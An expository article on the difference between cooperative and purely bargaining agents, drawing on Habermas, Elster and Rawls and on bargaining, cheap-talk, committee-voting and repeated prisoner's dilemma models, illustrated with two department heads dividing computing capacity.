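# Cooperative and purely bargaining behaviour among self-interested agents, and whether cooperation can be induced

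## Two ways to treat another party's position

Self-interested agents, whose goal is their own payoff or that of the person they act for, often have to decide things together, such as a budget, a contract or the text of a law. Political theorists and game theorists distinguish two ways such an agent can treat another party's stated position. It can treat the position as a claim, which deserves an answer on its merits whatever power its holder has, or as tactical information, used only as evidence of what the holder will accept, do or concede. A pure bargainer treats others' positions only as tactical information. A cooperative party has its own interests too, but it also treats others' positions as claims. Researchers have looked for this difference in committees, negotiations and laboratory games, and they now ask whether artificial agents acting for different people can be induced to cooperate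 or will only bargain for advantage.

Suppose a company has a fixed amount of computing capacity for the coming quarter and lets two departments, forecasting and speech recognition, decide how to divide it. If the two heads do not agree by Friday, the finance director will give each department 40 per cent and keep the remaining 20 per cent in reserve. The head of forecasting says her department needs 60 per cent.

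A cooperative head of speech recognition asks her what the 60 per cent is for. She may answer that her department has to retrain its models before a contract starts in March, and that the work needs the full 60 per cent. He can then consider whether the retraining could start later, whether a smaller model would do, and whether his own commitments are more urgent. He may accept 60, or he may tell her that the case is weak and that 45 seems fair to him. Treating her position as a claim obliges him to deal with the reason she gives, and to move if the reason is good, but he does not have to grant the claim.

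A pure bargainer in the same situation starts with the 60 per cent she asked for. It is the most she could hope for, since anything higher would leave him with less than the 40 per cent he gets by waiting for Friday. It is therefore probably an opening demand, and she would probably settle for less. He also considers her reason, but only for what he can learn about her. A department with a deadline in March loses more from a delay than he does, so he can take his time.

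The 40 per cent that each department gets on Friday is its outside option, meaning what it gets if the talks end without agreement. A pure bargainer will accept nothing below his own outside option and uses the other side's to judge how far he can push. A cooperative party also knows both figures, but does not treat them as settling what a fair division would be. Either conversation could end at 55 to 45, so a finance director who saw only the result could not tell which had taken place.

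### Habermas, Elster and Rawls

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the distinction its best-known form in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). In strategic action, a person aims at success and works out how to influence others' decisions. In communicative action, people coordinate by reaching an understanding about what is true and what they ought to do. Eriksen and Weigård (1997), in *Conceptualizing Politics*, come close to defining tactical information when they describe the strategic actor as seeing other people as external facts, like material things, except that these facts also act strategically.

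People can keep their own goals in communicative action. In a passage translated from the German in *Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy* (Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2010), Habermas writes that participants "pursue their individual goals", on the condition that they can coordinate their plans on the basis of a shared definition of the situation. His ideal is still demanding, because it requires that speakers be sincere, that no one be coerced, and that everyone be open to the better argument and presume that consensus is possible in principle. A party can fall well short of this ideal and still be cooperative in the sense used here. The two department heads may never agree on whose work matters more, and may finally split the difference, even though each has taken the other's reasons seriously.

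The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster applied the contrast to speech. Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, the French version of a chapter from 1995, uses "arguing" for attempts to persuade by reasons and "bargaining" for the exchange of threats and promises. People who argue claim that their assertions are valid, and a listener can attack those assertions as false, unfair or insincere. When people bargain, they claim that their threats and promises are credible, and the listener has to judge whether they would carry them out. Elster draws on Habermas for his account of arguing and on Thomas Schelling, the American economist who studied threats and commitments, for his account of bargaining. Real talks mix the two. Unions and employers who threaten each other with strikes and lockouts also dispute the firm's finances and the expected rate of inflation, and Elster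 remarks that such facts, like tomorrow's weather, can't be bargained over.

Credibility depends on what a party can do after it leaves the negotiation. In Elster's account, as Eriksen (2009) summarises it in *Explicating Social Action*, the parties' resources and how they use them determine the outcome of a bargain. Elster separates two kinds of resource. When members of an assembly trade votes, each threatens to withhold something that the assembly's own rules have given him. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, Elster reserves the term "threat-based bargaining" for cases where the power exists independently of the assembly, such as troops, crowds or a foreign ally. In the budget case, each head's consent to a division is equivalent to a vote, while a rival company's offer to hire the whole forecasting team would be an example of an outside resource.

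In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American political philosopher John Rawls drew the distinction between two qualities of a person, being rational and being reasonable. Rational agents pursue their own ends with judgement and skill. Reasonable persons are ready to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them, if assured that others will too. Rawls noted that in everyday speech we might call a proposal perfectly rational, given the proposers' strong bargaining position, but still unreasonable. He held that neither quality can replace the other, because people who were only reasonable would have no ends to advance by cooperating, and people who were only rational would not recognise that the claims of others have any validity of their own.

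Habermas distinguishes types of action, Elster types of utterance, and Rawls capacities that one person can have together. The same department head can argue on Monday and threaten on Tuesday. Rawls's version is the most useful for studying how agents treat one another because it concerns a standing disposition. In his terms, a cooperative party is both rational and reasonable. Elster's version has the advantage that an observer can hear threats and reasons, but not dispositions.

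### Having a stake and still answering a claim

Eriksen and Weigård think that in an open debate the weight of an argument matters, whatever strategic interest the speaker may have. In their view, political scientists are too quick to conclude that a party with something to lose cannot judge the other side's case on its merits. Some analysts assume that whenever a speaker's position coincides with his interest, his arguments must be a device for promoting that interest. Eriksen later gave the example of a government that requires immigrants to pass a language test before they can become citizens. The motive may be to keep numbers down. People can still ask whether the rule treats all immigrant communities alike, whether existing citizens would pass the test and whether integration really needs it, and the answers do not depend on the motive.

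Parties can bring their interests into such a discussion, but they must justify them with reasons other than self-interest. Elster argued in *The Market and the Forum* (1986) that "It is good for me" cannot count as a reason in a public debate, and that whoever starts to argue has already given up that kind of appeal. He later wrote that the speaker must at least be impartial, so that any difference in treatment rests on a property that anyone could in principle have. The head of forecasting therefore cannot say only that she wants 60 per cent, but she can say that a department with a contractual deadline should come first. If speech recognition has such a deadline next quarter, her own principle will then support his request.

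A pure bargainer can also learn to talk like this, and Elster's chapter on strategic argument is largely about why he would want to. Listeners concede more to a speaker who seems ready to take a loss rather than compromise on a principle. Appealing to the public interest makes private deals harder to detect, and giving reasons can win over people who have no stake. People disapprove of those who openly invoke their own advantage, and an opponent who loses to an impartial argument loses less face. All five motives are selfish, but on Elster's account the pretence would fail if everybody were known to be selfish, and it works because some people are sincere and nobody is sure which ones.

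The skilled pretender also avoids an argument that fits his interest too well, because a perfect fit arouses suspicion. In one of Elster's examples, Yale officials in the 1920s wanted to admit fewer Jewish students, but after a scandal at Harvard they would not announce a quota. They adopted geographical diversity as an aim in its own right, knowing that it would reduce the intake from New York. This policy could help a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee and hurt a Protestant from Hoboken, which made it hard to attack. The head of speech recognition could do the same by proposing to divide the capacity by number of users, after working out that this formula gives him 56 per cent.

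Elster and Eriksen draw opposite lessons from such cases. Elster finds it more realistic to assume self-interest and to treat norms as a constraint on it. Eriksen replies that it is a fallacy to infer a speaker's motive from the benefit an argument brings them, since people also sincerely believe things that suit them. He adds that the choice between the two explanations is empirical. Eriksen is right about the fallacy, but his reply does not make sincerity any easier to establish. Bächtiger and colleagues note that a speaker's true orientation is hard to verify, sometimes even for the speaker, and that a well-known index for coding the quality of debates leaves out sincerity for this reason.

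### Cooperative play and the prisoner's dilemma

Conduct is easier to observe than sincerity, but it can mislead too. Suppose the budget is settled and each department now has machines that stand idle at night. Each head decides whether to lend them without knowing the other's decision. If neither lends, each department has a payoff of 1. Lending lowers the lender's payoff by 1, because it has to rearrange its own work, and raises the borrower's by 2. If both lend, each ends with 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. If only one lends, the lender ends with 0 and the borrower with 3.

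| Forecasting's payoff, speech recognition's payoff | Speech recognition lends | Speech recognition keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecasting lends** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Forecasting keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, with lending as cooperation and keeping as defection. Each head gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does, getting 3 instead of 2 if the other lends and 1 instead of 0 if the other keeps. If both defect for this reason, they get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by lending. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest social dilemma, where each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

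Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of this game. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone. Eriksen and Weigård describe the two-player case as one in which each player is doing as well as possible given the other's choice. If both heads keep their machines, either one that starts to lend falls from 1 to 0. If both lend, either can rise from 2 to 3 by stopping, so mutual lending is not stable. An equilibrium can be worse for both parties than another outcome, as it is here. Many games also have several equilibria, and the definition does not determine which one the players will reach.

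Cooperative play means choosing the action that benefits the group at some personal sacrifice, whatever the reason. A pure bargainer will do this when it serves his interests, for example when the two heads face the same decision every night and refusing one night would lead the other to refuse the next. The finance director could get the same result by paying a bonus for lending, but in neither case does the bargainer treat his colleague's position as a claim.

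Defection in a single game can come from fear as well as greed, so a cooperative party may also defect. If the head of forecasting has good grounds to think that her colleague will keep his machines, lending hers would leave her with 0. Rawls's reasonable person likewise promises to honour fair terms only if assured that others will.

Kindness can also lead people to cooperate. Eriksen and Weigård point out that rational choice theory does not require egoism, since a person's preferences may include someone else's good. With the payoffs above, anyone who values the other's gain at more than half of his own will lend, because he gives up 1 to provide 2. Such a person still need not ask whether the other's request is justified, and may well give most to whoever complains most.

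### Four tests

If an observer can't tell from a party's words or the results whether it is cooperative or purely bargaining, they can change something in the situation and see whether the party's behaviour changes too. Four such changes distinguish the two better than a single look at the outcome does.

One can weaken the other side's bargaining power while keeping its reasons fixed. Suppose the finance director announces that, without an agreement, forecasting will get only 20 per cent, while speech recognition will still get 40, and the contract, the deadline and the size of the retraining job stay the same. If the two heads had been dividing the gain from agreement evenly, forecasting would have received 50 per cent under the old rule (its 40 plus half of the 20 in reserve) and would receive 40 under the new one (its 20 plus half of the 40 that would otherwise go to the reserve). If the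 head of speech recognition is a pure bargainer and notices the change, he takes the extra ten points. If he is cooperative, he has no new reason to offer less. He may even offer more, if he thinks that a department with little to fall back on has a stronger case, so the direction in which his offer changes matters as much as the size of the change.

Another change is to remove any future rounds. Elster (2015) observes that where the members of an assembly expect to work together afterwards, tit-for-tat reasoning may sustain the trading of votes, since each member keeps his side because the other can reward or punish him later. In a single round, or in one that both know to be the last, a pure bargainer no longer has this motive and defects in the prisoner's dilemma. A party might still defect out of fear that the other will, but an observer can remove that reason by letting one head choose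 after seeing that the other has already lent. He then chooses between 2 for lending and 3 for refusing, with no risk of 0. Someone who lends at that point is not doing it for his own payoff, though he may be kind or may not have grasped that no further round will follow.

Disclosure is a better guide to how a party treats claims in particular. Suppose one of the speech recognition projects has ended early, so the department needs eight points less than its head has been asking for, and nobody else knows. Arguing in Eriksen's sense requires speakers not to lie or withhold information, because the other side cannot assess a case without the relevant facts. A cooperative party therefore mentions that the project has ended, while a pure bargainer does so only if discovery is likely or if candour now will earn him trust that he can use later. Disclosure thus helps to tell the two apart mainly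 when concealment would have been safe and profitable.

The last test keeps a party's power low and varies her reasons, to see whether a good argument moves the listener. The head of forecasting, who has a poor outside option, no allies and no time, presents a thin case for 60 per cent on one occasion and a strong one on another. A cooperative listener responds differently to the two cases, while a pure bargainer should not, with an exception that follows from Elster's own analysis. Elster holds that the powerful bargain from strength while the weak argue from principle, and that arguing from principle works partly because the speaker seems unwilling to compromise. A listener who gives way for that reason has used her principle as tactical information about how stubborn she is. To rule this out, she must have no choice but to accept whatever the listener offers, and he must know it. The exchange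 must also be private, because in front of colleagues he might yield to avoid disapproval or to win over the finance director.

A party can pass any of these tests for the wrong reason, and one that suspects it is being tested has a motive to pass. But the wrong reasons differ from test to test. Kindness explains why a party lends in the last round, but not why its response depends on the quality of an argument. Concern for reputation explains candour in front of others, but not candour about something nobody else could have discovered.

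## Theory: a single negotiation between self-interested parties

Formal bargaining theory assumes that every party is a pure bargainer. Its models predict how much such parties can achieve in one meeting, with no reputation to protect and no later dealings to lose. Evidence that two negotiators are treating each other's positions as claims should include something that this baseline does not predict.

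### Dividing a gain that both parties can see

The simplest case leaves nothing to discover. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed that two highly rational parties have equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences. He asked how much each should expect from an agreement. His answer, the Nash bargaining solution, is the available agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

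where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the agreement to the two parties and d₁ and d₂ are the values of their outside options.

Nash derived the formula from four conditions. The parties do not settle for an agreement if another would be better for both (efficiency). If their situations are exactly symmetrical, they gain equally (symmetry). Removing options they would not have chosen does not change the result, and neither does changing the scale on which each party's satisfaction is measured. In the proof, Nash rescales the two utilities so that the agreement with the largest product gives each party a gain of 1. No available agreement can then offer gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between it and the first agreement would yield a larger product. All the available agreements therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which a gain of 1 each is still the best equal division.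 By efficiency and symmetry, that division is the solution for the larger set, and it remains the solution when the extra options are removed. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) shows that the efficiency condition can be replaced by individual rationality, which concerns only how each party fares compared with having no agreement.

In the budget case, let each department's payoff be its percentage of the computing capacity. With outside options of 40 each, forecasting's share x maximises (x − 40)(60 − x), which gives x = 50. Suppose a cloud provider then offers forecasting the equivalent of 50 per cent, on condition that the department moves all its work to the provider. Forecasting would use the offer only if the talks failed, but the product becomes (x − 50)(60 − x) and forecasting's share rises to 55, even though its reasons for wanting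 the capacity have not changed.

A better reason can even lower the share. If the March deadline makes a failure of the talks so damaging that forecasting's outside option is worth only 30 to it, the solution falls to 45. If forecasting instead needs every percentage point twice as badly as before, its gain doubles at every possible division, so the product is still largest at the same division. Urgency affects the solution in this model only by making the urgent party's outside option worse, which lowers that party's share.

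Nash described his solution as a set of "fair bargains". They are fair in that the two parties have equal bargaining skill and their gains are treated symmetrically, whether or not either party deserves what it gets. In his example, Bill and Jack barter small goods. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, and gains 12 units of utility to Jack's 5. If the same numbers were sums of money and the two could pay each other, the best exchange would create a total gain of 18 and each would get 9. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the analysis to situations where a party can improve its share by threatening to make disagreement worse for the other.

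### Hiding what a deal is worth

Nash assumed that neither party has private information, so his parties always reach an efficient agreement. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson dropped this assumption in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). In their game, a seller owns an object that a buyer wants. Only the seller knows his cost c, the lowest price he would accept, and only the buyer knows her value v, the highest price she would pay. Each secretly writes down a price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise they do not trade.

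Let cost and value be independent, and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the buyer expects asking prices to be spread evenly upwards from some lowest price a. If she raises her bid b slightly, she wins a few more deals, each worth about v − b to her. But she also pays half of the increase in every deal she would have made anyway, and the number of those is proportional to b − a. Her best bid balances the two effects:

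v − b = (b − a)/2, so b = (2/3)v + a/3.

The seller reasons in the same way from the highest bid he expects, e, and his best asking price is s = (2/3)c + e/3. In equilibrium both expectations must be right. The lowest asking price comes from a seller with a cost of 0, so a = e/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with a value of 1, so e = 2/3 + a/3. Together these give a = 1/4 and e = 3/4, and the two strategies are

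b = (2/3)v + 1/12 and s = (2/3)c + 1/4.

The buyer and seller trade when the buyer's bid b is at least the seller's ask s, which happens when the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c by at least 1/4. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.6 bids about 0.48 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks about 0.52. They don't trade, although a deal would have been worth 0.2 to them together.

The average loss depends on the difference d = v − c, which has density 1 − d for positive values. If both parties disclosed their values honestly and traded whenever d was positive, the expected gain would be the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. In the equilibrium they trade only when d is at least 1/4, so the integral starts at 1/4 and the expected gain is 1/6 − 5/192 = 9/64. The parties miss seven in sixteen of the deals that would have benefited both, but these are the least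 valuable ones, so the loss is only about 16 per cent of the possible gain.

This is a social dilemma. If both are honest, each can expect 1/12, or about 0.083, before learning their own figure. If both shade their prices as in the equilibrium, each expects about 0.070. But a buyer who faces an honest seller does best to bid two thirds of her value, which gives her an expected 0.111 and leaves the seller 0.037. Each party could exploit the other's true figure, so each misstates its own, which reduces the total gain they have to share.

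The linear strategies are only one equilibrium among many. In another, both parties name 1/2 whenever they would not lose by trading at that price, and otherwise name prices that rule out trade. In a third, they always name prices that rule out trade. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria, whose efficiency ranges from zero to the best that self-interested traders can attain. The linear equilibrium is still a reasonable benchmark, and people in the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* bid broadly in line with it.

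If negotiators saw the failed bids of 0.48 and 0.52 and knew the strategies, they could work backwards to the true values of 0.6 and 0.4 and discover that they had missed a profitable deal. Real negotiators might then try again, but if they expected a second chance, they would bid differently the first time. In the model of *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, the parties make successive offers and reveal their private information gradually, doing so faster when delay hurts them more. They lose part of the gain from the deal by waiting.

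### Why no rule removes the loss

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in general no bargaining procedure can remove the loss that occurs with sealed bids. They only had to prove this for rules under which honest reporting is an equilibrium, because such a rule can reproduce any equilibrium of any bargaining game. This is called the revelation principle. Under the rule, both parties report their true figures to a coordinator, who then does what their strategies would have done in the original game. Honest reporting is an equilibrium because anyone who gained by lying to the coordinator would already have gained by playing the original game differently.

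The theorem concerns a buyer and a seller whose private figures are independent and can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges. No rule can then satisfy all of the following at once:

- honest reporting is an equilibrium;
- taking part is voluntary, so that each party, knowing its own figure, expects at least not to lose;
- no outsider adds money;
- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

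The uniform case shows why. For the buyer to do best by reporting her value honestly, whatever it is, an efficient rule has to leave her an expected gain of at least 1/6, and the same holds for the seller. But trade creates an expected gain of only 1/6 in total, so an outsider would have to contribute the other 1/6. Without that money, the best possible rule produces trade only when value exceeds cost by at least 1/4, and the linear equilibrium of Chatterjee and Samuelson's game achieves this.

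A mediator with interests of his own makes the outcome worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out the most profitable rule for a broker who controls the only channel between the two parties. In the uniform case, he lets them trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2.

The theorem does not apply to every case. If cost is always either 1 or 4 and value always either 0 or 3, with equal chances, the parties can agree to trade at 2 whenever both are willing, and they lose no worthwhile trades. The literature reviewed in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that the loss vanishes as the number of buyers and sellers grows. In an earlier version of that paper, Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped the assumption that an extra unit of money is worth the same to a party however much it already has. They found that two parties can then trade efficiently if their preferences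 do not depend too strongly on their private information. In the standard case, though, a designer who wants two self-interested traders to be fully honest has to subsidize them.

### How much a biased speaker can credibly convey

Unlike a bid, which commits the bidder to a price, much of what people say in negotiations commits them to nothing. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk when sending them does not itself reduce the sender's payoff. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied how much a self-interested listener can learn from cheap talk.

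Suppose the finance director has a block of spare servers to allocate and wants to give the forecasting team exactly the percentage it needs. Only the head of forecasting knows that percentage, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. She always wants the allocation to be ten percentage points above the need, a bias of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the actual allocation and the one they want.

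She can't credibly state the exact figure. If the director believed her, she would add ten points to it, and he knows this. Suppose instead that she says only whether the need is below or above some cut-off x. The director responds with the middle of the range, x/2 for "low" and (1 + x)/2 for "high". For both messages to be credible, a head whose need is exactly x must not care which one she sends. Her ideal, x + 0.1, must then lie halfway between the two responses:

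x + 0.1 = (1 + 2x)/4, so x = 0.3.

The director allocates 15 per cent after "low" and 65 per cent after "high". If she needs 25, she would like 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so she truthfully says "low". If she needs 35, she would like 45 and truthfully says "high".

Three messages are impossible at this bias. The rule for the cut-offs in Wolitzky's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) implies that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three ranges would need lengths of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which together exceed the length of the scale. With two messages, the cut-off is 1/2 minus twice the bias. It reaches zero at a bias of 1/4, and from there on nothing she says is credible. At a bias of 0.1, even the crude two-way message reduces the director's expected loss by 63 per cent compared with no information, and she also prefers it to silence.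 Kono and Kandori corrected the original proof in a 2021 corrigendum, but the theorem stands.

*Signaling Games* (2007) describes two limits of the model. There is always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything and the speaker may as well talk at random, even if their interests are identical. And if the speaker always prefers a higher allocation, whatever the truth, cheap talk conveys nothing. The second limit applies to the original budget negotiation, where each head always wants more capacity, so a pure bargainer should give no weight to the other head's unsupported statement that she needs 60 per cent.

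A department head may do better by talking about two things at once. In Wolitzky's example, taken from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and wants the customer to buy either one. He cannot credibly praise both, but he can credibly say which is better because he earns the same either way. This raises the probability of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also benefits the customer. Similarly, the department head may be able to say credibly that she cares more about the timing of her capacity than about the amount, even if no one should believe what she says about the amount alone.

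### Committees that talk before they vote

A listener does not necessarily learn more from several biased speakers than from one. *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu, 2017) found that a listener who hears from several speakers still learns only part of the truth if the equilibrium has to survive small errors in what the speakers observe. In a committee, the speakers also vote, and the voting rule affects what they have an incentive to say.

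In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006), David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen compared unanimity with majority rule in this respect. Three managers deciding whether to launch a product can illustrate their argument. Each has tested the product privately and holds a favourable or unfavourable report. A keen manager wants to launch if at least one of the three reports is favourable, and a cautious one wants at least two. Each manager is as likely to be keen as cautious, and the others do not know which. They announce their reports and then vote.

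Under unanimity, a keen manager with an unfavourable report should lie if the other two will announce theirs honestly. If exactly one of them has a favourable report, his false announcement raises the count to two and wins over any cautious colleague. If neither does, he no longer wants the launch himself, but his vote alone is enough to stop it. Since lying can help him at no risk, it is not an equilibrium for all three to be honest.

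Under majority rule the other two can launch without him. If both are keen and both hold unfavourable reports, his lie leads them to launch a product that he would reject. Suppose the tests are right four times out of five and good and bad products are equally common. Given his own report, the others' reports are both unfavourable with probability 0.52, and exactly one is favourable with probability 0.32. The lie hurts him in the first case if both colleagues are keen, which has an overall probability of 0.52 × 1/4 = 0.13. It helps him in the second if both are cautious, which has an overall probability of 0.32 × 1/4 = 0.08. If he minds both kinds of mistake equally, he tells the truth. A cautious manager with a favourable report, who might be tempted to play it down, also does better to be honest.

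The example depends on his uncertainty about his colleagues, because the lie would also be safe under majority rule if he knew that both were cautious. Under unanimity, a member can exaggerate and still veto a bad bargain. Austen-Smith and Feddersen proved more generally that fully honest discussion is possible under unanimity only if everyone knows that all members always want the same decision. Majority rule can sometimes support fully honest discussion without such agreement.

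*Deliberative Voting* (Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv, 2007) shows something that at first seems to conflict with this conclusion: once members can talk before voting, all voting rules except unanimity lead to the same set of possible equilibrium outcomes. If a committee of seven discusses a decision and everybody then votes for the option the discussion favoured, no member can change the result by voting differently, whether the rule requires four votes or six. Nobody therefore has a reason to deviate, and the members can reach the same outcomes through discussion under any of the non-unanimous rules. The argument fails under unanimity because a single member can block the decision.

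The equivalence concerns which outcomes are possible, not which one a given committee will reach. A change of rule may still matter in practice if it changes what members expect of one another. In its simplest form, the argument also relies on members voting with the rest against their own judgement only because their votes make no difference, so a unanimous vote is poor evidence that anybody has been persuaded.

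Honesty is also poor evidence that an agent is not self-interested. The manager who tells the truth under majority rule is as self-interested as the one who lies under unanimity, and the only difference is that lying is riskier under majority rule.

### Costly lies and persuasive reasons

Most of these models assume that lying carries no penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds one that rises with the size of the lie, whether from audits, the work of falsifying figures or a dislike of lying. The speaker then reveals more than in the cheap-talk model, but still almost always exaggerates. The listener can correct for the exaggeration of speakers at the lower end and so learn their exact position. Speakers at the upper end run out of larger claims to make, so the listener cannot tell them apart. As the penalty becomes very large, the speaker comes close to telling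 the truth.

An honest party fares badly among people who exaggerate moderately. If the director expects every head to inflate her figure, he will discount truthful figures too, and an honest head will get less than she needs. Kartik links his result to experiments in which people communicate more than the cheap-talk model predicts.

A strong enough aversion to lying would also let the sealed-bid trade go through. A buyer and a seller who both refused to misstate their figures would write down 0.6 and 0.4 and trade at 0.5. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which covers only traders who misreport whenever it benefits them. Traders who refused to lie could still be pure bargainers in every other respect.

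In the models, discussion can change members' votes only by giving them new information. The three managers change their votes because they have learned facts about the tests, but the keen manager still wants one favourable report and the cautious one still wants two. Suppose the keen manager argues that two is too strict a standard for a product that the company can withdraw within a week, and the cautious one already knew it could be withdrawn. The argument tells her nothing new, so in the model it cannot change her vote. To represent a colleague who lowers her standard in response, a theorist would have to let discussion change what the members want as well as what they know.

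## Theory: repeated dealings, commitments and dispositions

Two pure bargainers who play the prisoner's dilemma once will both defect. They can avoid this if they expect to meet again, if they can bind themselves before they act, or if each can tell what kind of agent the other is. Game theorists and philosophers have worked out when each of these conditions leads to cooperation. Most of the conditions do not require the agents to have any regard for anybody's claims.

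### The threat of permanent defection

In the example of the two department heads with idle machines, each gets 2 if both lend and 1 if neither does. If only one lends, the keeper gets 3 and the lender gets 0. In the repeated version, after each night they face the same choice again with probability δ. Both follow a strategy that game theorists call Grim, which is to lend every night until the other fails to lend, and then never lend again.

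If the head of speech recognition goes on lending, he can expect a total of

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + ... = 2/(1 − δ).

If he keeps his machines tonight, he gets 3 at once and 1 on every later night, so his expected total is

3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Lending is at least as good as defecting if 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. If he defects, he gains 1 tonight and loses 1 on every later night. At δ = 1/2 there is one later night on average, so the gain equals the expected loss. The threat is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium.

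In *Partners or rivals?*, Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015) write the general threshold as (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. The most common values in the literature, T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, also give 1/2. They show that if Grim cannot enforce full cooperation, neither can any strategy that relies only on the previous round.

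The threat works only if the end is uncertain. If both heads know that there will be exactly ten nights, both will keep their machines for themselves on the tenth night, as they would in a single game. They then have no future cooperation to lose by doing the same on the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier night.

### What repetition permits

Cooperation is only one of the results that repetition makes possible. According to the folk theorem, if another round is likely enough, the parties can sustain as an equilibrium any average payoffs that some pattern of play could produce, provided each gets more than it could secure against an opponent determined to hurt it. In the lending game, a head can always secure 1 by keeping the machines.

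Suppose forecasting lends every night, while speech recognition lends on two nights and keeps its machines on the third. Over three nights forecasting gets 2, 2 and 0, an average of 4/3, and speech recognition gets 2, 2 and 3, an average of 7/3. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection, the head of forecasting does best to keep to it if δ is at least about 0.83. The arrangement favours speech recognition, but it still gives her more than the average of 1 she would get without it.

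Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* states in its introduction that one player gets more than the other in most of the equilibria that repetition creates. The two heads must therefore now bargain over which equilibrium to settle on. Nash's solution would give them 2 each, but the folk theorem contains no rule for choosing among equilibria.

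### Axelrod's tournaments and their lesson

Around 1980 the American political scientist Robert Axelrod tested ways of playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma by inviting researchers to submit computer programs. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the first tournament, each of 14 programs played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It averaged 504 points per match, and the runner-up averaged 500. Two players who always cooperated with each other would each have scored 600. Tit-for-tat also won the second tournament, which had 63 programs and matches of unknown length.

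Axelrod concluded that a successful strategy is nice (never the first to defect), retaliates against defection, forgives, and is easy for the other side to understand. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, but it won Axelrod's tournaments by earning good scores with many different opponents.

Later work found that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's format. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed the first tournament as a competition in two stages. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent the winner of each group to a final. Over all 756,756 possible divisions, tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of the finals, while the programs that had originally come second and sixth won 30 and 25 per cent. If Axelrod had counted matches won instead of points, tit-for-tat would have come last. But nice programs as a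 group still did well in the two-stage format, and the eight of them won 99.7 per cent of the finals.

The second tournament also favoured tit-for-tat. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran the tournament 25,000 times, because some of the programs choose moves partly by chance. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen, which tries to break out of cycles of retaliation, won 31 per cent, so it could easily have won the original tournament and become the famous strategy instead. The entrants had read about the first tournament, and many had designed their programs to work well with tit-for-tat. On average, the programs cooperated in 75 per cent of their moves.

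Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes. Suppose both heads follow it and one accidentally fails to lend. The other retaliates the next night, the first retaliates the night after, and so on. Each then alternates between 3 and 0, an average of 1.5 instead of 2. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 per cent of moves at random, Borufsen's program came tenth, overtaking tit-for-tat. They also enlarged the field to 272 strategies. Learning algorithms had produced 11 of the top 16, and some of these seemed to profit from exploiting weaker opponents. Borufsen's program came sixteenth, the best of the original entries.

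Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, found no single best strategy among 195 tested in thousands of tournaments. They kept Axelrod's advice to be nice, at least for long matches or matches without mistakes, but rejected his advice against being envious or clever. Strategies did best when they cooperated about as often as the rest of the field. A strategy's high cooperation rate in a tournament may therefore reflect its opponents more than the strategy itself.

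### Extortion

A self-interested player can also exploit an opponent's wish to cooperate. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a player who looks only at the previous round can force a fixed relation between the two scores, whatever the opponent does. In the extortionate version, she ensures that her gain over the mutual-defection payoff is some multiple of his.

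In the lending game, the head of forecasting can easily arrange a multiple of two. She keeps her machines on the first night. After that, she lends with probability 4/5 if he lent the night before, and never lends if he did not. Each time he lends, he gives up 1 and gets back an average of 4/5 × 2 = 1.6 the next night, a net gain of 0.6. She receives 2 and gives up an average of 4/5 × 1 = 0.8 the next night, a net gain of 1.2. In a long series her gain is therefore always twice his. If he lends every night, she averages 2.2 and he averages 1.6, and if he never lends, both get 1.

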